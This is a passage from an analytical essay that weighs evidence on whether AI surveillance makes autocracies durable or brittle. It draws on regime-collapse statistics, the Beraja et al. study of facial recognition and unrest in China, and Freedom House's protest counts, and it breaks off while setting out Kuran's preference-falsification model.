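# Evidence That Would Show Whether AI Makes Autocracies Durable or Brittle

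## What do the two camps expect AI to do to autocracies?

An autocracy is a state whose rulers can stay in power without winning free and fair elections. Autocracies include party states such as China, monarchies such as Saudi Arabia, military governments and countries ruled by one man. Nearly all of them watch their citizens, censor the news and punish opponents. Over the past decade or so, many have added artificial intelligence (AI) to these older methods. Face-recognition software identifies people in crowds, text-analysis programs search social media for forbidden subjects, and predictive systems combine police, bank and telephone records to estimate who might cause trouble.

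Political scientists and economists disagree about how AI tools will affect the autocracies that buy them. One camp expects AI to make these regimes durable, so that few people challenge them and those who do usually fail. The other expects AI to make them brittle, so that they seldom face visible challenges but are likely to fall with little warning once a serious crisis begins. Both camps expect little visible protest in ordinary times, so its absence does not show which camp is right.

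### Regimes, leaders and collapse

Dictators often lose power without their regimes ending. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010, so they had to decide when one ended and another began. They count regimes, meaning the group that holds power in a country and the rules, written or unwritten, by which it chooses leaders. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, a clerical elite replaced the monarchy and set new rules about who could rule. This counts as a change of regime, even though Iran remained an autocracy throughout.

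Collapse here means the end of a regime, even if another autocracy replaces it. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime, and that more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Counting every change of leader as a collapse will therefore underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half, while counting only transitions to democracy will overestimate their survival by 100 percent.

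Collapse risk, which statisticians call the hazard, is the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year falls during that year. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) extended the catalogue and found 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, excluding regimes that a foreign army overthrew. That is a collapse risk of 3.8 percent a year.

### The dictator's dilemma

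Both camps start from a problem much older than computers, to which the economist Ronald Wintrobe gave its modern name, the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler represses, the less he can learn about what people and officials really think. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) observed that a dictator can use force and money to make people obey, but neither shows him whether they mean it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him all their prizes for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. Wintrobe inferred that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

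Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, accept that repression keeps rulers ignorant but doubt that it therefore makes them less secure. They open with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989. His own officials had assembled the crowd, but it jeered him. Film of the event records his shock, and within four days he was dead. Repression had kept him ignorant, but it also has a direct effect that helps a ruler, because it gives him secret police and troops who can stop unrest before it spreads. Determining which effect is stronger requires a model.

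In theirs, a ruler is popular with probability *p*, and neither he nor the opposition can see whether he is. What they both see is a public sign of support, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular ruler gets them with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people cheer too. The probability that a ruler who hears cheers really is popular is therefore

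*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 40 percent. In a mild autocracy where an unpopular ruler hears cheers only 20 percent of the time, cheering raises the probability that he is popular to 77 percent. In a harsh one where *q* is 80 percent, cheering raises it only to 45 percent. If everybody always cheers, the probability stays at 40 percent, so the ruler learns nothing from the cheering.

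After hearing the crowd, the ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising has a drawback for him, though a smaller one in a more repressive state, and in the model it always works. If he holds back and the opposition challenges him, he survives only if he really is popular. In a mildly repressive regime the cheers are believable, so the opposition stays at home and the ruler faces no dilemma. In a very repressive one nobody believes the cheers, so he calls out his forces as a precaution and survives. He risks being overthrown only when repression is moderate and he was unlikely to be popular to begin with. Neither side can then be sure that the cheers are real, so the ruler gambles on holding back and the opposition gambles on challenging him.

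The model does not address AI, but it clarifies what each camp has to show. Ignorance alone does not bring a ruler down, because a ruler who knows he is poorly informed can keep troops on the streets. He falls when he trusts false information. The brittle camp therefore has to show that AI makes rulers more confident as well as worse informed. The durable camp has to show that the security forces will obey, which the model assumes but which is often in doubt in a real uprising.

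### Why AI might make autocracies durable

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright are the best-known advocates of the durable view. They argue for it in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), a Foreign Affairs article for general readers, and more cautiously in the working paper that supplied the collapse figures above. They write about digital repression, which is the use of digital tools, with or without AI, to monitor, censor or punish citizens.

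The argument begins with the falling cost of surveillance. By 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and somewhere between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million people. Most dictatorships could never have recruited, trained and paid such a force, let alone kept it loyal. Governments don't have to pay wages to software that reads text messages or tracks a phone around a city. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. Governments can also buy the technology from abroad. The Chinese firm Huawei had installed surveillance technology in more than a dozen authoritarian states by the time Frantz and colleagues wrote, and private Israeli companies were selling spying software to several others.

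Cheap monitoring lets governments arrest opponents early. The Chinese Communist Party gathers tax returns, bank statements, criminal files and medical records, and its analysts use AI to search them for early signs of dissent. The police can then detain a few likely organisers before a crowd forms. Frantz and colleagues argue that precision matters as much as speed, because indiscriminate violence turns indifferent people into enemies. They cite press reports that the Egyptian government planted software on dissidents' phones from 2016 onwards, read their files, tracked their movements and contacts, and used what it found to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

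Rulers can use the same tools to watch their own circle. Insiders were long the greater danger. Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell, and protests ended 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, protests ended 23 percent of the regimes that fell, and coups ended about 9 percent. As an example of insider surveillance, Frantz and colleagues note that Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online, which lets the leadership see which officials are performing badly. Watching generals for signs of a plot would be much harder, and complaints on social media would be little help.

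Finally, AI reduces the number of people a ruler depends on, including informers who invent things and police officers who have their own interests. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes the strongest form of the claim, from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited by how cruel the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI-enabled autocracies would not have this limit. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship and whom Truex interviewed, makes the narrower point that a government that relies on machines for information relies less on people whose incentives differ from its own. Replacing informers helps in quiet times, but a regime would be more likely to survive an uprising if it could also replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, which cameras cannot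 do.

Economists have reached a similar position. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more face recognition technology after unrest and had less unrest afterwards. They concluded that "AI innovation entrenches the regime". They also add a feedback loop to the case for durability. Government contracts help AI firms develop better products for both the police and commercial customers, so the regime gets both control and growth. Martin Beraja stresses that combination in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. It would remove an old reason for expecting autocracies to fail, which is that they stifle innovation.

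Advocates of durability also think AI can ease the dictator's dilemma. Frantz and colleagues expect better data analysis to help rulers read the public mood and address sources of discontent before they grow. They also note in Foreign Affairs that citizens who assume the state is watching will change their behaviour without any need for force. A government may not be able to have both benefits, because people who change their behaviour when watched don't reliably reveal what they think. The rival camp bases its case on this problem.

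### Why AI might make autocracies brittle

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) expect machine learning to mislead autocracies. They think of governments as systems that act, look at the results and correct themselves. In a democracy, voters, courts and newspapers do much of the correcting. Autocracies have weaker substitutes, such as petitions and clandestine opinion surveys, so machine learning appeals to them as a way to find out what people want without asking them. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) follow the data from the citizen up to the ruler and also conclude that machine learning will mislead autocracies.

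Ordinary citizens fake loyalty. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political view you don't privately hold because honesty is risky. Surveillance makes honesty riskier, so it should produce more preference falsification. Citizens also learn what the system flags and switch to coded language, private chats or meetings without telephones.

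Software is then trained on what these people do and say, and officials distort the record further as they pass it up to the leadership. A local official whose career depends on stability has reason to suppress reports of trouble, or to find threats everywhere if the leadership demands vigilance instead. Firms overstate the reliability of the surveillance systems they sell. And because real dissidents are so rare, even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people.

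Automated censorship also removes warning signs. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2013 study which suggested that Chinese censors may have been leaving many complaints online because the leadership found them useful. Frantz and colleagues count this tolerance among the strengths of digital surveillance. But once software can find and delete complaints as they appear, a ruler whose senior officials want protection from criticism will be tempted to delete them all. The internet then becomes quieter, but the ruler can no longer use it to learn what people are angry about.

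A ruler who distrusted his information could survive these problems, but the last step in the argument is that AI makes bad information look reliable. A risk score or a stability index seems exact in a way that an informer's gossip never did, and leaders may, as Anastasopoulos and Lian put it, "mistake measurement for knowledge". Farrell and colleagues add that a leader's ideology shapes what officials build the system to look for, so its output confirms what he already believed and he persists in bad policies.

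Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the fall to be sudden because of what they call the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. Many people obey because they believe the state sees everything. If they watch the system fail in public, they all lose that belief at the same time. Roberts, in the interview with Truex, describes a parallel weakness on the government's side, which she credits to the political scientist Eddie Yang. Where people censor themselves, software has few examples of dissent to learn from, so it may fail in a crisis, when people suddenly start discussing the subjects they had avoided. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* belongs to the same camp and forecasts that digital authoritarianism will become a regime's "Achilles' Heel".

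Anastasopoulos and Lian, who belong to the brittle camp, grant that AI is effective when police are looking for a known suspect or censors know which words to look for. They also grant that it can make repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run. The two camps therefore mostly agree that AI helps catch known dissidents, but they disagree about whether it helps a ruler notice a change of mood among millions of people who are not under suspicion.

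Overconfidence seems the weakest step in the argument. Rulers can distrust the data they are shown, and Farrell and colleagues themselves report that Xi Jinping came to worry about the numerical targets in his own antipoverty campaign. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better software would not fix the data, because frightened citizens and self-interested officials would still distort it. An advocate of durability could answer that payments, movements and private messages are harder to fake than opinions, and that more capable systems will draw on more of them. Jennifer Pan, a scholar of Chinese political communication who took part in the same interview as Roberts, thinks nobody yet knows the net effect on what governments learn, since the models that sort information also produce much more of it.

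### It may depend on the country

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reject both views. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, they argue that the political effect of AI depends on how capable the state already was, how strong civil society is and how the government uses the technology. By their account, China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations before it added digital tools, and it still relies on that network. AI has neither given such a state total control nor weakened it.

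Carrozza and colleagues think AI does more for aspiring autocracies, where rulers are still dismantling democracy, than for established ones. Aspiring autocracies never had an apparatus like China's and could not have built one quickly, but they can now buy parts of it ready-made, often under the label of a "safe city" project.

If AI helps new autocracies but does nothing for old ones, a test that averages over all autocracies will show a small benefit that describes neither group. The country that has gone furthest with digital surveillance has also kept its human watchers, which counts against reading the Stasi comparison to mean that AI simply replaces informers. AI may reduce the need for informers mainly in states that never had many.

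### Crises, and what happens in them

Félix, Duarte and colleagues, in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, complain that no comprehensive theory yet connects the use of AI to how long autocracies last. In the absence of one, some simple bookkeeping goes a long way:

collapse risk ≈ crisis rate × collapse given crisis

The crisis rate is the yearly probability that a regime faces a serious challenge, such as a mass uprising or an attempted coup. Collapse given crisis is the probability that the regime falls once such a challenge has begun. Multiplying the two gives only an approximate yearly probability of collapse, because a regime may face two crises in a year, or may lose power without a crisis, for instance by losing an election it expected to win.

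The following figures are invented, except for the ordinary autocracy's total, which matches the 3.8 percent that Frantz and colleagues observed. The last column assumes the same risk every year.

| Type of regime | Crisis rate | Collapse given crisis | Collapse risk per year | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autocracy | 20% | 19% | 3.8% | 46% |
| Brittle AI autocracy | 4% | 60% | 2.4% | 62% |
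| Durable AI autocracy | 10% | 10% | 1% | 82% |

The brittle regime has the fewest crises of the three, one every 25 years on average, so it would look the safest to anyone judging by unrest in the streets. It is three times as likely as the ordinary autocracy to fall in a crisis, but it will probably last longer. "AI makes autocracies brittle" and "AI makes autocracies last longer" can thus both be true of the same country, and unless the two camps define their terms before they look at the evidence, each can cite the same facts as support. To distinguish the two views, "durable" has to mean that a regime's risk of collapse is low and stays low in a crisis, not just that the regime lasts a long time.

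Brittleness also cannot raise a regime's collapse risk above its crisis rate. If the crisis rate is 4 percent, the collapse risk is at most 4 percent, even if every crisis is fatal. Farrell and colleagues claim more than this, because they expect hidden anger and false reporting to make regime failure more likely in the long run. For AI to substantially shorten the life of the regime in the table, crises would have to become more frequent again, perhaps as grievances pile up. That increase could come late, so a quiet first decade would not refute their prediction.

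A high rate of collapse in crises could also arise because AI prevents mostly the crises that regimes would have survived anyway. Over a hundred years of rule, such as ten regimes lasting ten years each, the rates in the table imply that ordinary autocracies would go through 20 crises, survive about 16 and fall in about four. Brittle ones would go through four crises and fall in two or three. If AI had done nothing except prevent crises, it would have prevented nearly 15 survivable ones and only one or two fatal ones. Surveillance that stops small plots and local marches, but cannot stop nationwide anger, would produce this pattern without making any regime weaker against any particular challenge. The pattern would fit the definition of brittle, but it would not show that faked loyalty and bad data were the cause.

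Much of the evidence for durability concerns only how often crises occur. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, which bears on that rate. But "entrenches" also implies that a regime is less likely to collapse once a crisis begins, and their data contain no case of the Chinese regime falling or nearly falling.

### How much an observation can settle

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither view.

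Suppose a year without unrest is 90 percent probable on one view and 85 percent probable on the other. The ratio is 90 divided by 85, or about 1.06, so someone who began with even odds should end the year just over 51 percent confident in the favoured view. Ten such years would still give a ratio below 2, even if each year were independent evidence. They seldom are, because whatever kept a country quiet one year is usually still there the next.

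A crisis provides more evidence than a quiet year. On the invented figures in the table, a brittle regime falls in 60 percent of crises and a durable one in 10 percent, so a single collapse favours brittleness by a ratio of 6 and would move an undecided observer to 86 percent confidence in it. Shifting opinion as far would take more than thirty independent quiet years. Survival is weaker evidence than collapse because a durable regime survives 90 percent of crises and a brittle one 40 percent, a ratio of 2.25, which would move the same observer to 69 percent confidence in durability.

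Some observations between quiet streets and a crisis are hard to interpret, and purges are an example. A purge is a ruler's removal of officials or officers outside routine retirement and rotation. A well-informed ruler might purge real plotters, while a frightened one might purge able people in case they become plotters, and outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives the frightened ruler more to lose, so he values loyalty over competence and bad decisions become more likely. The model produces this result without AI, so a purge of competent officials would be weak evidence about AI even if its motive were known.

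The ratings in the last column below are judgements about how much the two predictions differ and how easily other causes could produce the same result.

| Observable | If AI makes autocracies durable | If AI makes autocracies brittle | How well it separates the views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Less of it | Less of it, until a sudden outburst | Hardly at all |
| Hidden discontent | May exist, but the ruler knows about it | Widespread, and the ruler does not know | Moderately; surveys cannot show what the ruler knows |
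| Yearly collapse risk | Far below that of ordinary autocracies | Perhaps somewhat lower, possibly rising later | Weakly |
| Behaviour in crises | The regime usually survives | The regime usually falls, and quickly | Best of all, but crises are rare |
| Policy mistakes | Fewer, and soon corrected | Larger, and corrected late | Moderately; many other things cause mistakes |
| Accuracy of state predictions | Good warning of real threats | Many false alarms, and mass unrest missed | Moderately; well if an uprising takes the state by surprise |
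| Purges | Few, and aimed at real plotters | Broad and repeated, with loyalty put before competence | Weakly; rulers hide their reasons |

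## Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

Less protest would be consistent with AI making autocracies either durable or brittle. The question still matters because some crises begin as protests, and both accounts of a quiet AI autocracy assume that surveillance keeps people off the streets. In the most careful test so far, Beraja and colleagues compared police purchases of facial recognition with unrest across 344 Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas one level below a province. Their results suggest that police AI reduces local unrest. A separate count of protests in China rose until 2025 and then fell sharply in 2026, but it is unclear how much of the rise or the fall reflects a change in actual street protests.

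### What the police bought after unrest

The unrest data come from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which uses software to record events from news articles around the world. For China between 2014 and 2020, Beraja and colleagues found 9,267 protests (such as demonstrations and hunger strikes), demands (such as for aid or a change of policy), and threats (such as to boycott). Going by the study's averages, only about a quarter of these events were protests, so "unrest" here mostly means demands and threats.

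To measure the purchases, the researchers searched almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 and matched them to 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies, mostly police forces. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

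When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher, police purchases of AI in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Purchases had barely begun to rise before the unrest, and the increase faded in later quarters, which suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This gives some support to the argument that AI reduces the number of people a ruler depends on, but it is evidence about police recruits and tells us little about the troops who face a crowd.

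### Using the weather to test whether it worked

Checking whether prefectures with more police AI had less unrest afterwards could be misleading, because the police buy AI where there has been trouble, and trouble tends to recur in the same places. Prefectures with a lot of AI could therefore have more unrest than others even if the technology reduced it.

Beraja and colleagues needed something that affects unrest but that the police do not control, so they used the weather. Weather can keep people at home, slow the police down or cause hardship that people blame on the government. They combined 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure for choosing the most useful predictors from a large set, to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest.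 Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was one of the strongest predictors. Weather alone predicted little, presumably because on most days nobody is planning a protest that the weather could encourage or prevent.

From these predictions they built a measure of how favourable each quarter's weather was to unrest. They then asked whether favourable weather produced less extra unrest in prefectures that already had a lot of police AI. In symbols, for prefecture *i* in quarter *t*:

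Unrest(*i*, *t*) = *β*₁ × AI(*i*, *t* − 1) + *β*₂ × Weather(*i*, *t*) + *β*₃ × Weather(*i*, *t*) × AI(*i*, *t* − 1) + *α*(*t*) + *γ*(*i*) + *δ*(*t*) × *X*(*i*) + *ε*(*i*, *t*)

AI is the stock of police AI contracts that the prefecture had built up by the end of the previous quarter. The term *α* absorbs anything that affects the whole country in a given quarter, and *γ* absorbs lasting differences between prefectures. *X* stands for the prefecture's economic output, population or government revenue, whose influence may vary from quarter to quarter, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of favourable weather on unrest is then

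*β*₂ + *β*₃ × AI

If police AI dampens unrest, *β*₃ should be negative. The table gives the estimates for four choices of *X*, with each interaction's significance level in brackets. Significance at the 10 percent level means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero less than 10 percent of the time. All the weather effects are significant at the 1 percent level.

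| Allowing for | Weather effect (*β*₂) | Weather × police AI (*β*₃) | Weather × non-police AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 0.918 | −0.227 (10%) | −0.044 (not significant) |
| Population | 0.952 | −0.273 (5%) | −0.051 (not significant) |
| Government revenue | 0.918 | −0.226 (10%) | −0.044 (not significant) |
| All three | 0.951 | −0.266 (5%) | −0.047 (not significant) |

In the first row, a prefecture with an average stock of police AI has 0.918 standard deviations more unrest when the weather is one standard deviation more favourable. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase is 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, about a quarter smaller. But the estimate is imprecise. In the last row, the standard error of the interaction is 0.125, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2 percent to one of about 54 percent. AI probably dampens unrest in these data, but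 the effect could be trivial or very large.

### How far to trust the result

Using the weather solves only part of the problem, because police forces do not buy AI at random. Prefectures with a lot of it may also have richer, better-run governments that handle discontent well. Beraja and colleagues checked for this with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They tested AI bought by public-sector banks, hospitals and schools. A modern, competent local government might buy plenty of this AI too, but it should not stop protests. The last column of the table shows that it had no significant effect. Since purchases of both kinds grew steadily over the period, this result is also evidence against the possibility that unrest became less sensitive to weather everywhere over time.

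The placebo test is less decisive than it looks, because a significant estimate and an insignificant one may not reliably differ. If the police and non-police estimates are roughly independent, the difference between them is only borderline, with a p-value of around 0.1. Other checks support the result. Past unrest did not change the effect of weather, so earlier crackdowns are unlikely to explain the result. Local leaders' prospects of promotion did not change the effect of weather either, and allowing for police hiring left the AI estimate almost unchanged at −0.272.

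The evidence is stronger for AI and cameras together. When Beraja and colleagues replaced the stock of AI with the stock of AI multiplied by the stock of cameras, the interaction with weather lay between −0.57 and −0.66, significant at the 5 percent level or better. They describe this as cutting the weather effect in half, though the coefficients imply a reduction of 60 to 70 percent. Cameras alone had no such effect, as we would expect if the software suppresses protest but needs good pictures. In average weather, however, prefectures with more of both had more unrest, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The most likely reason is that the police had equipped the most restless places, which also makes a simple comparison between prefectures unreliable.

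Censorship could also produce this result. Suppose that governments with a lot of police AI also keep a quarter of local unrest out of the news. Favourable weather would then appear to cause a quarter less unrest in those places than it really did, even if the AI had prevented none. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Their totals also resembled those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. These checks make the censorship explanation less likely, but they would not detect a local government that suppressed news of all three equally.

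Even if the estimate is right, it covers a narrow part of the dispute. The unrest data stop in 2020, before the current generation of AI, and the purchases concern facial recognition, not systems that read messages or predict who will cause trouble. A count of contracts also does not show how well the police used what they bought. More importantly, the study measures local unrest and leaves out the few national events, which are the most likely to threaten the regime. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

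### The China Dissent Monitor

Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, has tracked dissent in China since 2022. Its *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026) recorded 5,343 events in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024. Workers led more than half of the events in the last quarter of 2025, most often because employers had not paid them. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, dissent might be expected to fall in a country that keeps buying it, as China does.

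Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor mainly covers people acting together in public places, though it includes some online and less public dissent. *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) lists its sources as news reports, civil society organisations and Chinese social media, which its researchers search partly with a machine-learning program from Doublethink Lab. According to a Freedom House interview with Kevin Slaten, who leads the research, the team has to work fast because some posts disappear within minutes, and searches for words connected with dissent return few results. Ethnic minorities and activists seldom appear in the posts because the police watch them especially closely, so the team relies on specialist organisations for news of them.

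The counts have fallen since early 2026. The Monitor logged 846 events in the second quarter, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花* (吳 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the third-quarter count as 948, 33 percent fewer than a year earlier, and the total from June 2022 through that quarter as 16,845.

Wage protests increase every winter before the Lunar New Year, so this comparison uses only third quarters. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 5* (2023) recorded 707 events, *Issue 9* (2024) recorded 937 and *Issue 10* (2025) recorded 1,392, before the count dropped to 948 in 2026. These first counts are provisional. The running total grew by 1,025 between the last two issues although the new quarter contained only 948 events, so Freedom House evidently adds events to earlier quarters when it finds them late.

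Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. On 12 February 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". By the Monitor's preliminary estimate, the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, was about half its pre-campaign level from March to June. Slaten's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens*, published by Freedom House that September, still described a rise in protest.

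The Monitor nearly closed in 2025. The journalist Laurie Chen reported that the US government provided 88 percent of Freedom House's revenue in 2024, and when the government froze foreign aid in January 2025, the Monitor had to suspend its research. Its website was offline for several months until Freedom House relaunched the project on 11 June 2025 with money from private donors. Freedom House's *Past Issues* lists no report between November 2024 and October 2025. The Monitor is publishing again, most recently Issue 13 on 29 October 2026, but on short-term funding. The pause is unlikely to explain the rise in 2025, because researchers returning after several months would miss many posts that had since disappeared.

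The increase in 2025 is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' finding. They compared prefectures with more and less police AI, whereas the Monitor's national total has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many protests there would have been without AI. The economy probably pushed the number up. China's property slump left companies short of money, and labour protests rose by 58 percent in 2025. In official figures, which do not depend on what censors leave online, the number of pay disputes that workers filed with local labour offices rose from 109,000 in 2007 to 665,000 in 2024. Surveillance could have prevented many protests while grievances grew fast enough to raise the total anyway.

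### Why counts of protest disagree

Every count records only some protests, and the share can be tiny. GDELT yielded about 1,300 events of unrest a year for China, while openDemocracy's *A sea of dissent* cites a Chinese sociologist's estimate of more than 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. The definitions and years differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The Oxus Society's *Mapping Patterns of Dissent in Eurasia* could confirm 107 protests in Kyrgyzstan in 2018, while the country's interior ministry listed 552. Freedom House says its own total for China is very likely an undercount.

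Undercounting protests would distort a trend little if the missing share stayed the same, but that share changes for different reasons in different sources. News reports favour large or unusual events, and their number depends on which outlets exist and what editors may print. Radio Free Asia, which helped to confirm the GDELT totals, lost its US government grant in March 2025, according to its statement in *RFA President* (2025). A database that draws on its reporting could show fewer protests in China simply because fewer journalists were covering them.

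Social media posts capture many small protests that no newspaper would cover, but censors remove some kinds of posts more than others. When Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025, two-thirds had disappeared. The proportion was about 80 percent for posts about people petitioning the government, posts from Beijing and posts that showed violence against protesters. The sample also included only posts that had stayed up long enough for the team to find. The protests with the most political meaning, which matter most for the crisis rate, are therefore the most likely to be missing from the count.

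Field reports from activists and organisations in touch with protesters can fill some of these gaps, but the people who collect them take great risks. If police detain these people, protest will appear to decline even if it has not. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reported that the citizen journalist Xiao Wu had been missing since 14 September. Police in Guangzhou had reportedly detained him, and informed sources linked the arrest to his work on a review of labour-rights incidents in 2025.

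Researchers' counting rules also affect the totals. The Oxus Society counts each day of a strike as a separate event, so longer strikes look like more protests. In ACLED (2023), another widely used database, the China entries are mainly arrests, disappearances, attacks and crackdowns, so a harsher government would push the count up even if fewer people dared to protest.

Protests may also become smaller. In a hypothetical country, surveillance halves the number of large protests, with 500 people each, while small ones, with 20 people each, become more common. News reports pick up 50 percent of the large protests and 1 percent of the small ones. Researchers who search social media find 60 percent of the large protests and 30 percent of the small ones. Stricter censorship then halves both of the shares they find.

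| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large protests | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Small protests | 900 | 1,200 | +33% |
| People taking part | 68,000 | 49,000 | −28% |
| News count | 59 | 37 | −37% |
| Social media count, same censorship | 330 | 390 | +18% |
| Social media count, stricter censorship | 330 | 195 | −41% |

A researcher using protest counts from news reports would conclude that surveillance reduces protest, while one using counts from social media for the same country would conclude that it has failed to. Stricter censorship would then make the two counts agree, even if actual protest did not change any further.

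The Monitor's figures for 2026 have the same problem. In the second quarter, it recorded 55 percent as many protests as a year earlier. If censorship halved the share of protests it finds, the true number rose by 10 percent (0.55 / 0.5 = 1.1). If that share fell by only 30 percent, the true number fell by 21 percent. The drop in Douyin posts doesn't show which estimate is closer, because fewer protests would also have produced fewer posts. The abrupt change after February suggests that censorship explains much of the drop in recorded protests, but it is still unclear whether the true number rose or fell.

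### From protests to crises

Even a perfect count of protests would be a poor measure of the crisis rate, because few protests threaten the regime. Workers led 44 percent of the Monitor's events in the third quarter of 2026 and homeowners 27 percent, 吳 reports. Most of these protesters want their wages or an honest property manager, and many of their targets are private companies. Most protests are also small. The 668 events in the Monitor's first report involved at least 8,755 people, an average of at least 13 each, and only about 7 percent drew between 100 and 999 (The Washington Times, 2022). A regime can survive thousands of these a year. Protest counts also leave out attempted coups.

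Some small protests grow quickly, which limits what surveillance can prevent. Freedom House has documented at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to one person, or in one case to animals, brought hundreds of people into the streets. In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, in Sichuan Province, protested what they saw as officials' weak response to the bullying of a teenage girl. The police cracked down, and by evening the crowd had grown from hundreds to thousands, some of them chanting for democracy. In Chongqing in June 2026, the police detained people protesting the abuse of cats and dogs, and more residents came out in response. Facial recognition is most useful against people the police already have reason to follow, and protests like these give them little time to identify anyone beforehand. The authorities still ended the Jiangyou and Chongqing protests by force, and neither threatened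 the regime.

The number of protests that spread to several cities or turn against the national leadership would be a better guide to the crisis rate. The demonstrations against Covid restrictions in November 2022 spread across the country, and Global Voices' *Chinese citizens find ways to dissent despite the risks* (2023) notes that Xi Jinping eventually reversed the policy. But such waves are too rare to show a trend within one country. The evidence from Beraja and colleagues makes it more likely that AI lowers the crisis rate, since fewer local protests mean fewer chances for one to spread, but it does not show by how much. If AI mainly stops protests that would have stayed local, it could cut unrest by a quarter and leave the crisis rate almost unchanged.

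How likely a regime is to collapse in a crisis is harder still to infer, because a regime that would survive most uprisings and one that would fall in most of them can have identical protest records until an uprising happens. With the invented crisis rates used earlier, 4 percent a year for the brittle regime and 10 percent for the durable one, the brittle regime has a 75 percent chance of going seven years without a crisis, and the durable one has a 48 percent chance. Seven calm years, the length of the period Beraja and colleagues studied, would then slightly favour brittleness, by a ratio of about 1.6. Researchers need cases in which a regime with heavy surveillance faced a mass uprising, as Iran's did in 2026, to estimate how often such regimes fall in a crisis.

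## Can a quiet country be close to revolt without anyone knowing?

In theory it can. People who dislike their government may stay quiet because they expect everyone else to stay quiet, and a small event can then bring many of them into the streets at once. The brittle camp takes this idea from *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). It is much harder to tell whether a particular country is in that position. Surveys suggest that Chinese citizens overstate their support for the government by 4 to nearly 30 percentage points, but there is little evidence that surveillance has widened the gap between stated and actual support.

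### Why people wait for one another

Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him in after his French visa expired in April.

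In Kuran's model, people weigh two things when they choose which side to support in public. One is how others will treat them, which depends on how many people are on each side. The other is the discomfort of pretending. Let *x* be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of people they expect to support it openly. The person sides with the opposition when

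*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

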